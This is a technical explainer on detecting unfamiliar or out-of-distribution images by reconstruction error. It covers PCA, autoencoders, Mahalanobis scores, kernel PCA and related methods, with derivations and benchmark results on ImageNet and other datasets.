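*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that an input can lie any distance from the training data and still have zero reconstruction error. The proof, which revisits a 1988 analysis by Bourlard and Kamp, requires only that the components have length one and are at right angles to each other. If the $k$ retained components are the columns of a matrix $U$, then $U^TU$ is the identity matrix and the reconstruction of $x$ is $\hat{x} = \bar{x} + UU^T(x-\bar{x})$.

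Now choose any $k$ numbers, write them as a vector $c$, and build the input $a = \bar{x} + Uc$. Its reconstruction is

$$\hat{a} = \bar{x} + UU^{T}Uc = \bar{x} + Uc = a,$$

so its error is zero whatever the numbers are.

It remains to show that $a$ can be far from every training image $x_j$. The line from $x_j$ to its own reconstruction $\hat{x}_j$ is at right angles to the subspace, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

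$$\lVert a - x_j\rVert^2 = \lVert x_j - \hat{x}_j\rVert^2 + \lVert a - \hat{x}_j\rVert^2 \ge \lVert a - \hat{x}_j\rVert^2.$$

There are finitely many training images, so all their reconstructions lie within some distance $R$ of the mean. If $t > R + \delta$, the input $a = \bar{x} + t\,u_1$ is more than $\delta$ from every reconstruction and, by the inequality, from every training image. Since $\delta$ can be any number, such an input can be arbitrarily far from the training images.

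Pixel values stop at black and white, which limits how far a real image can lie from the training mean, but the limit still allows large distances. Suppose the first component of a set of 128-by-128 pictures is a uniform brightening, and the overall brightness of the training pictures has a standard deviation of 10 grey levels. A picture 100 levels brighter than the mean then lies ten standard deviations, or 12,800 units, away along that component, and the brightening adds nothing to its reconstruction error.

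Turk and Pentland's recogniser would notice that such a picture is far from every known person, but would take it for a stranger's face.

### Adding the distance within the subspace

The obvious remedy is to measure how far an input lies from the mean inside the subspace, and to count that against it. Plain distance is a poor measure, since 30 units along a component with a variance of 50 is much more unusual than 30 units along one with a variance of 5,000. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing each squared weight by the variance along its component:

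$$d(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{w_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $p$ is the number of pixels. (Strictly, this is the square of the distance.) If ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution, $d$ ranks them exactly by how improbable they are.

The full sum is not practical for images. It needs every component, and with a few hundred training images most eigenvalues are zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Moghaddam and Pentland (1995), in *Probabilistic Visual Learning for Object Detection*, keep the first $k$ terms and replace all the discarded eigenvalues by a single number $\rho$:

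$$\hat{d}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{w_i^2}{\lambda_i} + \frac{e(x)^2}{\rho}.$$

The first part is the variance-scaled distance within the subspace, and the second is the squared reconstruction error in units of $\rho$. They choose $\rho$ to bring the simplified distribution as close as possible to the full one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average difference between the two log densities). This means minimising

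$$J(\rho) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=k+1}^{p}\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\rho} - 1 + \ln\frac{\rho}{\lambda_i}\right),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives the average of the discarded eigenvalues:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{p-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{p}\lambda_i.$$

With this choice, the combined score has the same average over ordinary inputs as the full Mahalanobis distance. As explained earlier, $\rho$ is too small when there are too few training images, so the alarm threshold for this score should also come from held-out images.

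In the six-eigenvalue example with three components kept, $\rho$ is 3.33. Input B, 30 units out along direction 1, scores $900/50 = 18$. Inputs A and C both have a squared error of 36 and score $36/3.33 = 10.8$. Box's approximation gives a 95% threshold of about 13 for the combined score.

| Input | Squared error (threshold 29) | Combined score (threshold 13) |
|---|---|---|
| A: 6 along direction 5 | 36, flagged | 10.8, accepted |
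| B: 30 along direction 1 | 0, accepted | 18, flagged |
| C: 6 along direction 4 | 36, flagged | 10.8, accepted |

The combined score catches B but no longer catches A, which matters because A is also a rare kind of input. The score includes the ordinary variation of the three retained directions, so its threshold has to be higher. An input that deviates only in the discarded directions now needs a squared error of about 44 to be flagged, instead of 29. Using the exact eigenvalues would not have caught A either, because its full Mahalanobis distance is 12 and the threshold for six dimensions is 12.6.

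Another option is to run two alarms, one on the reconstruction error and one on the distance within the subspace, and split the allowed false alarms equally between them. B then scores 18, far above its threshold of 9.3. The threshold on the squared error rises to 36 or 37, depending on the approximation, so A is borderline. Both options lose some sensitivity because the same number of false alarms has to cover more directions.

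For whole pictures, two separate alarms seem clearly better than one combined score. With 16,384 pixels, the combined score averages about 16,384 on ordinary inputs, and only 40 of that comes from inside the subspace if the detector keeps 40 components. Even in the most favourable case, where all the discarded eigenvalues are equal, the score has a standard deviation of about 181, so B's contribution of 18 would be too small to stand out from ordinary variation. An otherwise average input would have to lie about 17 standard deviations out along a retained component to reach the combined score's 95% threshold, compared with about 4.5 for a separate alarm on the 40 weights.

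Moghaddam and Pentland found that the combined score worked better in practice, though on a different task. The eye detector mentioned earlier, from Pentland, Moghaddam and Starner's *View-Based and Modular Eigenspaces for Face Recognition* (1994), used the reconstruction error alone. At the same detection rate, it raised about a tenth as many false alarms as matching against an average eye. The 1995 test used five components and about 7,000 face photographs from the same collection. Of the three methods, the combined score gave the best trade-off between detections and false alarms. At a 95% detection rate, it raised nearly a hundred times fewer false alarms than matching against the average eye. The "unfamiliar" inputs were other patches of the same photographs, so the test supports using the score to find objects but is only indirect evidence about detecting distribution shift.

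The score also relies on ordinary inputs forming a single cluster around the mean. If the training set contains front views and profiles, the mean lies between two clusters, and an input near the mean gets a low score even though it resembles neither view. For such cases, Moghaddam and Pentland replace the distance within the subspace with a mixture of several normal distributions fitted to the weights.

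### Faded images

The part of an image that the reconstruction leaves out is $(I - UU^T)(x-\bar{x})$, which is proportional to the deviation from the mean. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, writes the squared error as a quadratic form in the centred input, which expresses the same fact. So if one lowers an image's contrast around the mean image by a factor $\alpha$,

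$$x_\alpha = \bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad e(x_\alpha) = \alpha\, e(x).$$

An image with a reconstruction error of 60 is well above an alarm threshold of 20. Reducing its contrast to 30% lowers the error to 18, so the image passes. The combined score does not help, because scaling the contrast by $\alpha$ multiplies every weight by $\alpha$ and the score by $\alpha^2$.

Fading towards the mean image is not quite what fog or a weak lamp does. For a face detector, an image at 10% contrast around the mean is nine parts average face and one part sofa, and calling it a face is not unreasonable. Ordinary fading pulls an image towards a uniform grey $g$, and then

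$$e(x_\alpha) \le \alpha\, e(x) + (1-\alpha)\, e(g).$$

The result therefore depends on how well the subspace reproduces plain grey. The average of many varied photographs is nearly featureless, so for a detector trained on them, fading an image to grey is almost the same as fading it to the average. The average face, however, has eyes and a mouth, and plain grey may be some distance from face space.

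Measurements are consistent with this, although they come from autoencoders rather than PCA. An autoencoder is a neural network that, like PCA, compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it, but it is not restricted to a flat subspace. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained one on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested its reconstruction error as a detector of constant grey images. The AUROC was 0.6%, so the grey images almost always had a smaller error than the photographs. The same kind of network trained on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits on a uniform background, detected constant images with an AUROC of 93.4%.

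One remedy is a two-sided alarm, which also flags unusually small errors. It works better when the errors of ordinary images vary less. In the six-eigenvalue example with three components kept, the average squared error is 10, but 2.5% of ordinary inputs have errors below about 0.6. If the lower threshold is set at that level, a typical input would have to lose three-quarters of its contrast to trigger the alarm. The errors vary much less if many discarded components contribute. If they behave like a chi-square variable with 100 degrees of freedom, the lower threshold is 74% of the average, and a typical image triggers the alarm after losing 14% of its contrast. The lower threshold adds false alarms, so the upper threshold has to rise to keep the total within the permitted rate.

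Moghaddam and Pentland removed the effect of contrast in another way. Before computing the score, they subtracted each patch's average brightness and scaled the result to length one. A faded patch then gets the same score as the original, so a sofa is no longer mistaken for a face because its contrast is low. But the detector also can't detect fog on the camera if the fog only fades the image.

### Blurred and simple images

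Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variance, and truncation mostly discards fine detail. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) computed the first 36 components of 11,788 bird photographs, and the last of these had visibly finer patterns than the first. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) rebuilt images of galaxies from 32 components and measured sharpness as the average brightness difference between neighbouring pixels. Sharpness fell by about half, from 0.0205 in the originals to 0.0106 in the reconstructions.

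Reconstruction error largely measures the detail lost when components are discarded. Blurring an image removes detail beforehand, so the reconstruction loses less. If a blur halves an input's weight on every discarded component and leaves the retained ones unchanged, the squared error falls to a quarter, and the blurred input scores as more normal than the sharp one.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) measured how well PCA on raw pixels detects different kinds of image damage. The detectors were trained on ordinary MNIST digits, then tested on separating altered digits from unaltered ones. These are some of the AUROC values for PCA and an autoencoder.

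| Change to the digits | PCA | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 100% | 100% |
| Added stripe | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 98.1% | 100% |
| Glass blur | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| Motion blur | 24.3% | 95.1% |
| Rotation | 24.9% | 53.4% |
| Change of size | 14.5% | 40.4% |

PCA detects noise and stripes perfectly, because they add detail that the components can't reproduce. It also detects fog, presumably because fog lightens backgrounds that are always black in training. Motion-blurred digits, however, usually had a smaller error than unblurred ones. Rotation and resizing also scored below chance, perhaps partly because resampling the pixels softens edges. Blur does not always lower the error, since glass blur scored 70.7%, perhaps because it also scatters pixels.

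A detector that reconstructs smooth images with little error will also accept unfamiliar images that are smooth. The standard example is training on CIFAR-10 and testing on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Many SVHN images show little besides a digit on a plain wall. Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder, trained on CIFAR-10, detected SVHN with an AUROC of 17.5%. For a network trained on small versions of the more varied ImageNet photographs, the AUROC was 10.2%. Both networks detected pure noise with an AUROC of 100%, so a failure of training does not explain the SVHN results.

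Methods that don't use reconstruction can also give smooth images a lower error. In *Novelty Detection Via Blurring*, Choi and Chung (2019) blurred CIFAR-10 images by simplifying each colour channel, and found that an autoencoder had a lower loss on the blurred images than on the originals. So did random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the outputs of another, randomly initialised network, and treats images with a large prediction error as unfamiliar. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, random network distillation had an AUROC of 21.1% on SVHN, and a detector based on a different kind of autoencoder had 23.0%.

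The paper also tests a two-sided score, the distance between an image's prediction error and the average training error. This raised the AUROC on SVHN from 21.1% to 41.1%, which is still below chance. The errors on SVHN were low but usually closer to the average than the errors on CIFAR-10, which vary widely. The two-sided score also did slightly worse on two other sets of unfamiliar images, where the one-sided score had worked well. A two-sided score therefore helps little when ordinary images differ a lot in their amount of detail.

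Choi and Chung had more success because they knew that smooth unfamiliar images tend to have a small error, and used blurred copies of the training images as examples of what to reject. Their network learns to predict one random network on sharp images and a different one on blurred images, so its error against the first is high for any smooth image. The AUROC on SVHN rose to 98.1%. They used unfamiliar images to choose the amount of blur, but a fixed rule that needs no such images still gave 96.7%.

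### Do nonlinear autoencoders escape?

In the table above, the autoencoder succeeded on motion blur, where PCA failed, but both failed on changes of size. The autoencoder is not generally the better detector. The same review compared the two at spotting defects in 15 sets of photographs of manufactured goods and materials, and PCA had the higher AUROC on 12.

Bouman and Heskes examined whether autoencoders also reconstruct inputs far from the training data. Linear autoencoders do, because a fully trained one finds the same subspace as PCA. Its encoder may use different coordinates for that subspace, but the decoder reverses the change, so the zero-error proof still holds.

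Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Suppose all the training points lie on a diagonal line in two dimensions. A small ReLU autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly by keeping its unit on for all of them. A point a thousand times farther along the diagonal also keeps the unit on, so the network reconstructs it perfectly too. Bouman and Heskes found a similar effect with 100 points drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution. A region well outside the training points had near-perfect reconstruction, with lower error than much of the region the points occupied. Their explanation is that no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network acts as a fixed linear map, like PCA.

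Sigmoid units, which level off for very large or very small inputs, largely avoided this. But when the training data formed two separate clusters, the sigmoid network had low error in part of the gap between them. Deep networks with sigmoid units are also harder to train.

Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on MNIST's 4s, 5s and 7s, with a code of only two numbers. This let them decode every code on a grid into an image and measure how well the network reconstructed that image. One of these codes, away from those of the training digits, produced a shape that was not a recognisable digit. The network reconstructed this shape with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal digit was 8.47. A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for real digits.

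These images are artificial, and a camera may never produce anything like them. The failures did not appear in every run but depended on the choice of digits and the random starting values, and some regions of low error disappeared and returned between rounds of training. Not all of these regions were harmful, since one contained only an unusually slanted 1. Still, a user who has only ordinary images can't tell from their errors whether a network has such regions. Bouman and Heskes advise searching for them before relying on the detector, using a grid for short codes and gradient-based optimisation for longer ones.

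Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, defend autoencoders against the related charge that they may learn to copy every input. They prove, by counting equations and unknowns, that copying is impossible if the code has fewer than half as many numbers as the layer before it. For the linear layers they consider, a simpler argument gives the stronger result that $d$ numbers can't encode $D$ independent ones whenever $d$ is less than $D$.

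The conclusion is right, but it doesn't account for Bouman and Heskes's result, which used a two-number code, far below the limit Cai and colleagues set. A detector can fail without being able to copy every image. PCA with 40 components can't copy most images, but it copies every image in a 40-dimensional subspace. Cai and colleagues themselves observed that networks within their limit still reconstructed some abnormal regions.

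Some researchers recommend narrowing the code until it can hold only the normal variation. On one set of chest X-rays, reducing the code from 128 numbers to 4 raised the AUROC from 60.5% to 72.9%. On a set of brain scans, a code of 32 numbers did best, with an AUROC of 87.1%, while a code of 4 gave only 70.8%. The width of the code plays the same role as $k$ in PCA and is just as hard to choose. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, calls the width the most effective control but notes that researchers still choose the best value from test results, which a user trying to detect an unknown shift doesn't have.

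Yoon and colleagues address the problem by training a normalised autoencoder. During training, they repeatedly search for images that it reconstructs well and raise the error on those images while lowering it on the real ones. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, this raised the AUROC from 17.5% to 92.0% on SVHN and from 0.6% to 96.3% on constant grey images. They also showed that, under certain conditions, the method makes the error proportional to the Mahalanobis distance for a linear autoencoder whose code is at least as wide as its input. In the linear case, their method is therefore close to Moghaddam and Pentland's.

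The search makes training much slower, but scoring a new image takes no longer. The method's performance still depends on the width of the code, but less than an ordinary autoencoder's does. In a test that held out the digit 9, an ordinary autoencoder had its best AUROC, 82.5%, with a code of 8 numbers, and fell to 61.4% with 16. The normalised version scored above 82.5% at every width tested from 16 to 128, but only 72.3% at 8.

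## Reconstruction error in a neural network's features

Reconstruction error computed from pixels depends heavily on contrast and fine detail but much less on what a picture shows. Researchers have therefore applied the same method to feature vectors, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image at an inner layer. Without modification, the method barely beats chance on the standard test with large photographs, mainly because unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones. Correcting for length removes much of the problem.

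### From pixels to feature vectors

A classifier network passes an image through a series of layers, the last of which computes a score for each class, called a logit, from the feature vector produced by the layer before it. ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, reduces a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers) to 2,048 features. Training adjusts the features until they separate the classes, so they depend more on objects and their parts than on the brightness of single pixels. Two photographs of the same dog in different light have very different pixel values but should have similar feature vectors.

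The procedure is the same as for faces, with feature vectors in place of pixels. The user runs the training images through a trained classifier and applies PCA to their feature vectors, whose mean is $\mu$. For a new image with feature vector $h$ and reconstruction $\hat{h}$, the error is $e = \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert$. The classifier doesn't change, and the extra computation is small because the network already computes $h$.

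Using feature vectors also eases the shortage of training data that affects pixel detectors. ImageNet-1K, the usual collection for this kind of test, has 1,281,167 training photographs. This gives about 626 photographs for each of ResNet50's 2,048 dimensions, whereas a pixel detector for faces has only a few hundred pictures for 16,384 dimensions. With as much data as ImageNet-1K provides, even the small eigenvalues can be estimated fairly reliably. The alarm threshold should still come from held-out images, because the network, like the principal components, was fitted to the training images.

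The drawback is that the detector can respond only to what the features record. Images that differ only in ways that don't affect the features have the same reconstruction error, and an attacker can exploit this.

### Unfamiliar images have shorter vectors

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the method to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They kept 256 of the 2,048 components, which preserved about 90% of the variation in the training features. Their out-of-distribution (OOD) images came from four collections that share no categories with ImageNet-1K: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures (surfaces and patterns). The reconstruction errors of the OOD images largely overlapped with those of the ImageNet-1K images, although the researchers had expected the OOD errors to be larger.

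To find out why, they split the error into two factors. The centred vector $h-\mu$, its projection onto the retained subspace and the part left over form a right-angled triangle, with the centred vector as the longest side. If $\theta$ is the angle between the centred vector and its projection, then

$$e = \lVert h-\mu\rVert \,\sin\theta.$$

OOD images tended to have larger angles, as expected, but their centred vectors tended to be shorter, and the two differences roughly cancelled in the reconstruction error. For example, a familiar image whose vector has a length of 20 and an angle of 25° has an error of 20 × sin 25°, or about 8.5. An unfamiliar image with a length of 14 and an angle of 37° has an error of 14 × sin 37°, or about 8.4, although a much larger share of its vector lies outside the subspace.

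Guan and colleagues put the average squared length of the features at 393 for ImageNet-1K, and at no more than 370 for iNaturalist, 335 for SUN, 334 for Places and 388 for Textures. The true gap is probably wider. An average squared length needs no correction for skewed data, but they multiplied the measured variances of the OOD features by about 1.45, the largest such correction their model allows, and left the ImageNet-1K variances unchanged.

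They leave open why the OOD vectors vary less. One plausible reason is that each feature responds to patterns that help distinguish the training classes, and an unfamiliar image contains fewer of these patterns. The error then shrinks, as it does for a faded picture.

Their remedy is to divide the error by the length of the feature vector:

$$r = \frac{\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the length of the centred vector would leave exactly $\sin\theta$. Guan and colleagues used the uncentred length, which also tends to be larger for familiar images. The corrected errors were usually higher for OOD images, but Guan and colleagues call the separation "still weak" and give no AUROC for it. They use the corrected error only in combination with another score, such as

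$$D = (1-r)\,\log\sum_{c}\exp(f_c),$$

where $f_c$ is the logit for class $c$. The second factor is known as the energy score (up to its sign), and it is high when the network gives at least one class a high logit. A low value of $D$ marks an image as unfamiliar.

The combination raised the energy score's average AUROC over the four collections from 86.2% to 88.8%. Guan and colleagues also combined the error with ReAct, a method that clips unusually large features before computing the energy score. Adding the error raised ReAct's AUROC from 93.0% to 95.8% and lowered its FPR95 from 31.4% to 18.7%. The largest gain was on Textures, where FPR95 fell from 47.3% to 18.7%. The corrected error evidently contains information that the logits lack, particularly about textures.

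### Normalising before PCA

In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured the reconstruction error by itself. They used the same four OOD collections and a publicly released ResNet50. Their figures for standard detectors match those of Guan and colleagues, so the two sets of results are comparable.

Plain PCA had an average AUROC of 57.5% and an FPR95 of 84.4%. The AUROC varied widely between collections. It was 87.8% on Textures, but 52.0% on iNaturalist, 45.2% on Places and 44.9% on SUN. A photograph from Places or SUN therefore had a smaller reconstruction error than a familiar photograph slightly more than half the time.

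Fang and colleagues then scaled every feature vector to length one before computing the mean and the components. This change raised the AUROC to 83.9% and cut FPR95 to 58.4%. On Textures, the AUROC rose to 98.3%.

Normalising first removes the effect of length completely, which dividing the finished error by the length does not. Suppose a feature vector keeps its direction but shrinks to half its length. After normalisation it is the same vector as before, so its error is the same. If $P$ denotes projection onto the discarded directions, the corrected error of Guan and colleagues becomes

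$$\frac{\lVert P(h/2-\mu)\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert/2} = \frac{\lVert P(h-2\mu)\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

so the mean now counts twice as much. Depending on the direction of the mean, this can raise or lower the result.

Fang and colleagues explain the improvement differently. PCA subtracts the mean of the familiar vectors from every new vector, and they argue that this mean is the wrong centre for OOD vectors of a different length. Normalisation does bring the familiar and OOD means closer together, but an offset between them can't explain why unfamiliar scenes had such small errors. The average squared error of OOD images is their variance in the discarded directions plus the squared offset in those directions, so an offset can only increase it. The smaller variation that Guan and colleagues found explains the small errors better.

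### From a flat subspace to a curved one

The retained subspace is still flat after normalisation. The feature vectors of 1,000 categories form many clusters, and a flat subspace that passes through two clusters also contains the points between them. Kernel PCA replaces the flat subspace with a curved one. Fang and colleagues use a cosine-Gaussian kernel, which works in four steps.

The first step is the normalisation already described. The word "cosine" comes from this step, because the dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them.

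The second step defines a similarity between any two normalised vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2\right).$$

Identical vectors have a similarity of 1. If $\gamma = 1$, the similarity is 0.89 for vectors 20° apart, 0.37 at 60° and 0.14 at 90°. A larger $\gamma$ makes the similarity fall faster as the angle grows.

In the third step, each vector $a$ is replaced by a new vector $\Phi(a)$, chosen so that the dot product of two new vectors equals the similarity of the old ones:

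$$\Phi(a)^{T}\Phi(b) = k(a,b).$$

The fourth step is to run ordinary PCA on the new vectors and measure their reconstruction error. If an image's features don't resemble those of any training image, its similarity to all of them is low. Its new vector is therefore nearly at right angles to theirs, so the components can't reconstruct it.

The exact $\Phi(a)$ has infinitely many entries. The classical workaround is a table of the similarities between all pairs of training images, but for ImageNet-1K this table would have over 1.6 trillion entries. Fang and colleagues therefore try two approximations.

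One approximation, random Fourier features, draws 4,096 random directions $\omega_i$ from a normal distribution with variance $2\gamma$ in each coordinate, and the same number of random angles $u_i$. The new vector has the entries

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{M}}\,\cos(\omega_i^{T}a+u_i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,M,$$

where $M$ is 4,096. To see why this works, take the product $2\cos(\omega^{T}a+u)\cos(\omega^{T}b+u)$. Its average over all angles $u$ is $\cos(\omega^{T}(a-b))$, and the average of that over the normal distribution is $\exp(-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2)$. With thousands of random draws, the dot product is close to the true similarity.

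The other approximation, the Nyström method, uses 2,048 training images as landmarks. It represents each new image as a vector of its similarities to the landmarks, then applies a linear transformation that makes the dot product of any two landmarks' vectors equal their similarity.

The table gives the AUROC on each collection, followed by the two averages. All rows use the same network and the same images.

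| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PCA | 52.0% | 44.9% | 45.2% | 87.8% | 57.5% | 84.4% |
| PCA after normalising | 83.4% | 79.9% | 73.8% | 98.3% | 83.9% | 58.4% |
| Kernel PCA, random features | 89.3% | 83.7% | 78.9% | 98.1% | 87.5% | 48.6% |
| Kernel PCA, landmarks | 91.2% | 90.2% | 85.3% | 97.4% | 91.0% | 38.2% |
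| Energy score (no PCA) | 90.0% | 85.9% | 82.9% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 58.4% |

The kernel helps on iNaturalist and the scene datasets, but not on Textures, where normalised PCA is already near the maximum. Normalisation is still essential. Without it, a Gaussian kernel with random features had an average AUROC of 50.6%, close to chance.

The advantage of landmarks over random features depends on which images serve as landmarks. Fang and colleagues use the training images with the lowest logits overall, which are those the network is least confident about. Randomly chosen landmarks gave an AUROC of 87.2%, about the same as random features. Using the images the network was most confident about gave 83.8%, about the same as without a Gaussian kernel. They suggest that uncertain images lie near the edge of the familiar region, so landmarks there mark it more precisely. Unlike plain reconstruction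 error, the best version therefore also uses the classifier's logits.

### Settings and cost

The landmark version works best when it keeps over 99% of the variance, while the random-feature version does better with a moderate share. Fang and colleagues suggest that random features may concentrate the useful information in fewer components. A threshold above 99% leaves only very small variations in the error, which would be mostly noise if the training set were small. With more than a million images and 2,048 dimensions, even the low-variance components can be estimated well.

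The score that Guan and colleagues built from corrected error and logits is less sensitive to $k$, the number of components kept. Its performance declined slowly as $k$ decreased, and it still worked well when the subspace held only 70% of the variation. Part of this stability presumably comes from the logits, which don't depend on $k$.

The kernel width $\gamma$ must also be tuned. If $\gamma$ is very large, all images are dissimilar to one another, and PCA has no common structure to find. If it is very small, kernel PCA approaches ordinary PCA. The landmark version is the more sensitive of the two. Fang and colleagues show the effect of each setting on the four OOD collections themselves, and they list having to tune as a limitation. Someone who doesn't know what shift to expect has no such collections to tune on.

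They also tried features from earlier in the network. ResNet50 has four main blocks of layers, and the landmark version had an AUROC of 67.9% on features from the first block, 68.3% on the second, 80.5% on the third and 91.0% on the last. Early layers record edges and other fine patterns, so this is some evidence that using the network's features instead of pixels helps detect new kinds of object and scene. It may not hold for a blurred lens or a noisy sensor, which the four collections don't test.

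Kernel PCA needs little memory or computing time. An alternative is to compare an image's normalised feature vector with that of every training image and use the distance to the nearest. That method had an AUROC of 85.0%, needed about 20 gigabytes to store the training vectors, and took about 16 milliseconds per image. The landmark version of kernel PCA needed 83 megabytes and took 0.2 milliseconds per image.

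### Combining the error with the logits

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, is a 2022 method by Haoqi Wang and colleagues that Guan and colleagues consider the closest to their own. It takes the length $e$ of the part of the feature vector that lies outside a principal subspace, and treats it as the logit of an extra class, "unfamiliar". A factor $\alpha$ brings it to about the same scale as the real logits. The score is the probability that the network's usual formula, the softmax, then gives to the extra class:

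$$p = \frac{\exp(\alpha e)}{\exp(\alpha e)+\sum_c \exp(f_c)}.$$

The value of $p$ is high when much of the vector lies outside the subspace and no real class has a high logit. Short vectors should do less harm here than in plain PCA, because they usually produce small logits, which raise $p$.

On the ResNet50 benchmark, however, ViM did slightly worse than the energy score, which uses only the logits. ViM's average AUROC was 85.8% against 86.2%, and its average FPR95 was 61.8% against 58.4%. ViM was far better on Textures, with an FPR95 of 15.0% against 53.7%, but worse on the other three collections. This fits the results for plain PCA, whose reconstruction error was informative on Textures and close to useless elsewhere.

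In an earlier paper, also titled *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) put their own reconstruction errors into the formula of Guan and colleagues. Combined with the energy score, the error after normalisation gave an AUROC of 89.4% and the error from the random-feature kernel gave 92.6%, compared with 88.8% for the corrected error. The differences were smaller with ReAct, where the AUROCs were 95.5%, 96.0% and 95.8%, in the same order. In the 2025 paper, the landmark version with ReAct had an AUROC of 96.8% and an FPR95 of 15.3%.

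ReAct alone had an AUROC of 93.0% and an FPR95 of 31.4%, better than the best kernel error by itself. On this benchmark, reconstruction error is more useful when added to a good logit-based score than when it replaces one.

### How much depends on the network's training

The figures so far come from a ResNet50 with standard training, which optimises only for correct classification. Supervised contrastive training also optimises the network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. With a ResNet50 trained this way, AUROC on the same four collections rose from 83.9% to 92.2% for normalised PCA and from 91.0% to 94.9% for the landmark kernel. The change of training improved normalised PCA more than the Gaussian kernel did.

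Kernel PCA was less impressive on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Fang and colleagues tested one that was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The landmark version of kernel PCA had an AUROC of 88.9% and an FPR95 of 41.9%. The energy score was about as good, at 87.9% and 41.0%, and ViM was better, at 89.9% and 38.8%. A version of the Mahalanobis distance with normalised features reached 91.3% and 40.3%.

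Fang and colleagues report a new best result on the transformer from combining their two kernel errors. The FPR95 of 32.2% was a new best, but the AUROC of 88.6% was lower than that of several older methods. On Textures, the combination had an AUROC of 78.1%, whereas the random-feature version alone had 89.2%.

A broader comparison gave more favourable results for reconstruction on transformers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many detectors across two types of network, three training methods and four sets of training images. On transformers fine-tuned for the task, scores based on reconstruction and residuals ranked highest. On convolutional networks, such as ResNet50, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest for OOD images close to the training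 data, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive for images farther away.

These rankings can't be compared with the ImageNet-1K figures. The training images came from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which all contain small images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also used a different measure, ranking detectors by how well they reduce the network's mistakes as it rejects more of its least certain answers. A detector can do well on this measure by catching familiar images that the network misclassifies, which doesn't raise its AUROC for OOD detection.

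More generally, they found that the ranking depends on how tightly the features of each class cluster around the class mean. They measured this and related properties on a trained network's training data and used them to predict which detectors would suit that network. When they trained the predictor on one convolutional design and applied it to another, the average shortfall from the best available detector was 55–80% smaller with its shortlist than with any fixed choice. The predictor needs no OOD images for the new network, which makes it more practical than tuning on a benchmark, but its shortlist still depends on how detectors performed on the OOD images used to build the predictor.

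### Learning a second subspace from example outliers

PCA chooses its subspace to fit familiar images, without any information about unfamiliar ones. RecOE, a method that Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses a collection of example outliers to learn two subspaces, one for familiar images and one for the outliers. A new image gets the score

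$$S = E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}},$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are its squared reconstruction errors in the two subspaces, after normalisation. A low score means that the outlier subspace fits the image relatively well, so the detector flags it.

The method adjusts the network and both subspaces together. Training lowers each group's error in its own subspace and penalises a low error in the other group's subspace. It also penalises overlap between the subspaces, while a standard classification loss preserves the network's ability to classify. The penalty for a low error in the wrong subspace is meant to stop once the error passes a margin, which Shen and colleagues set to 5 for ImageNet-1K. But the squared error of a normalised vector can't exceed 4, because neither the vector nor the mean is longer than 1. The penalty therefore never stops, and training always pushes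 these errors higher.

With ResNet50 and outliers from ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset related to ImageNet-1K, RecOE had an AUROC of 91.1% and an FPR95 of 36.3% on the same four OOD collections. Shen and colleagues compare this with 87.5% and 48.6% for kernel PCA with random features. They don't include the landmark version, which reached 91.0% and 38.2% without outliers or retraining. The 0.1-point difference in AUROC between RecOE and the landmark version is smaller than the variation between RecOE's training runs.

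Their figures for plain PCA and kernel PCA agree closely with those of Fang and colleagues, but their AUROC for the energy score is lower, at 79.5% compared with 86.2% in the other studies. RecOE's lead over logit-based methods therefore looks larger in their tables than it would in those of Fang and colleagues.

RecOE and the landmark kernel have nearly equal averages but fail on different images. On iNaturalist, RecOE wrongly accepted 7.9% of OOD images and the landmark kernel 38.6%. On Textures, RecOE accepted 55.1% and the kernel 13.2%. A likely reason is the choice of outliers from ImageNet-21K, which contains many plants and animals but few pictures of bare surfaces.

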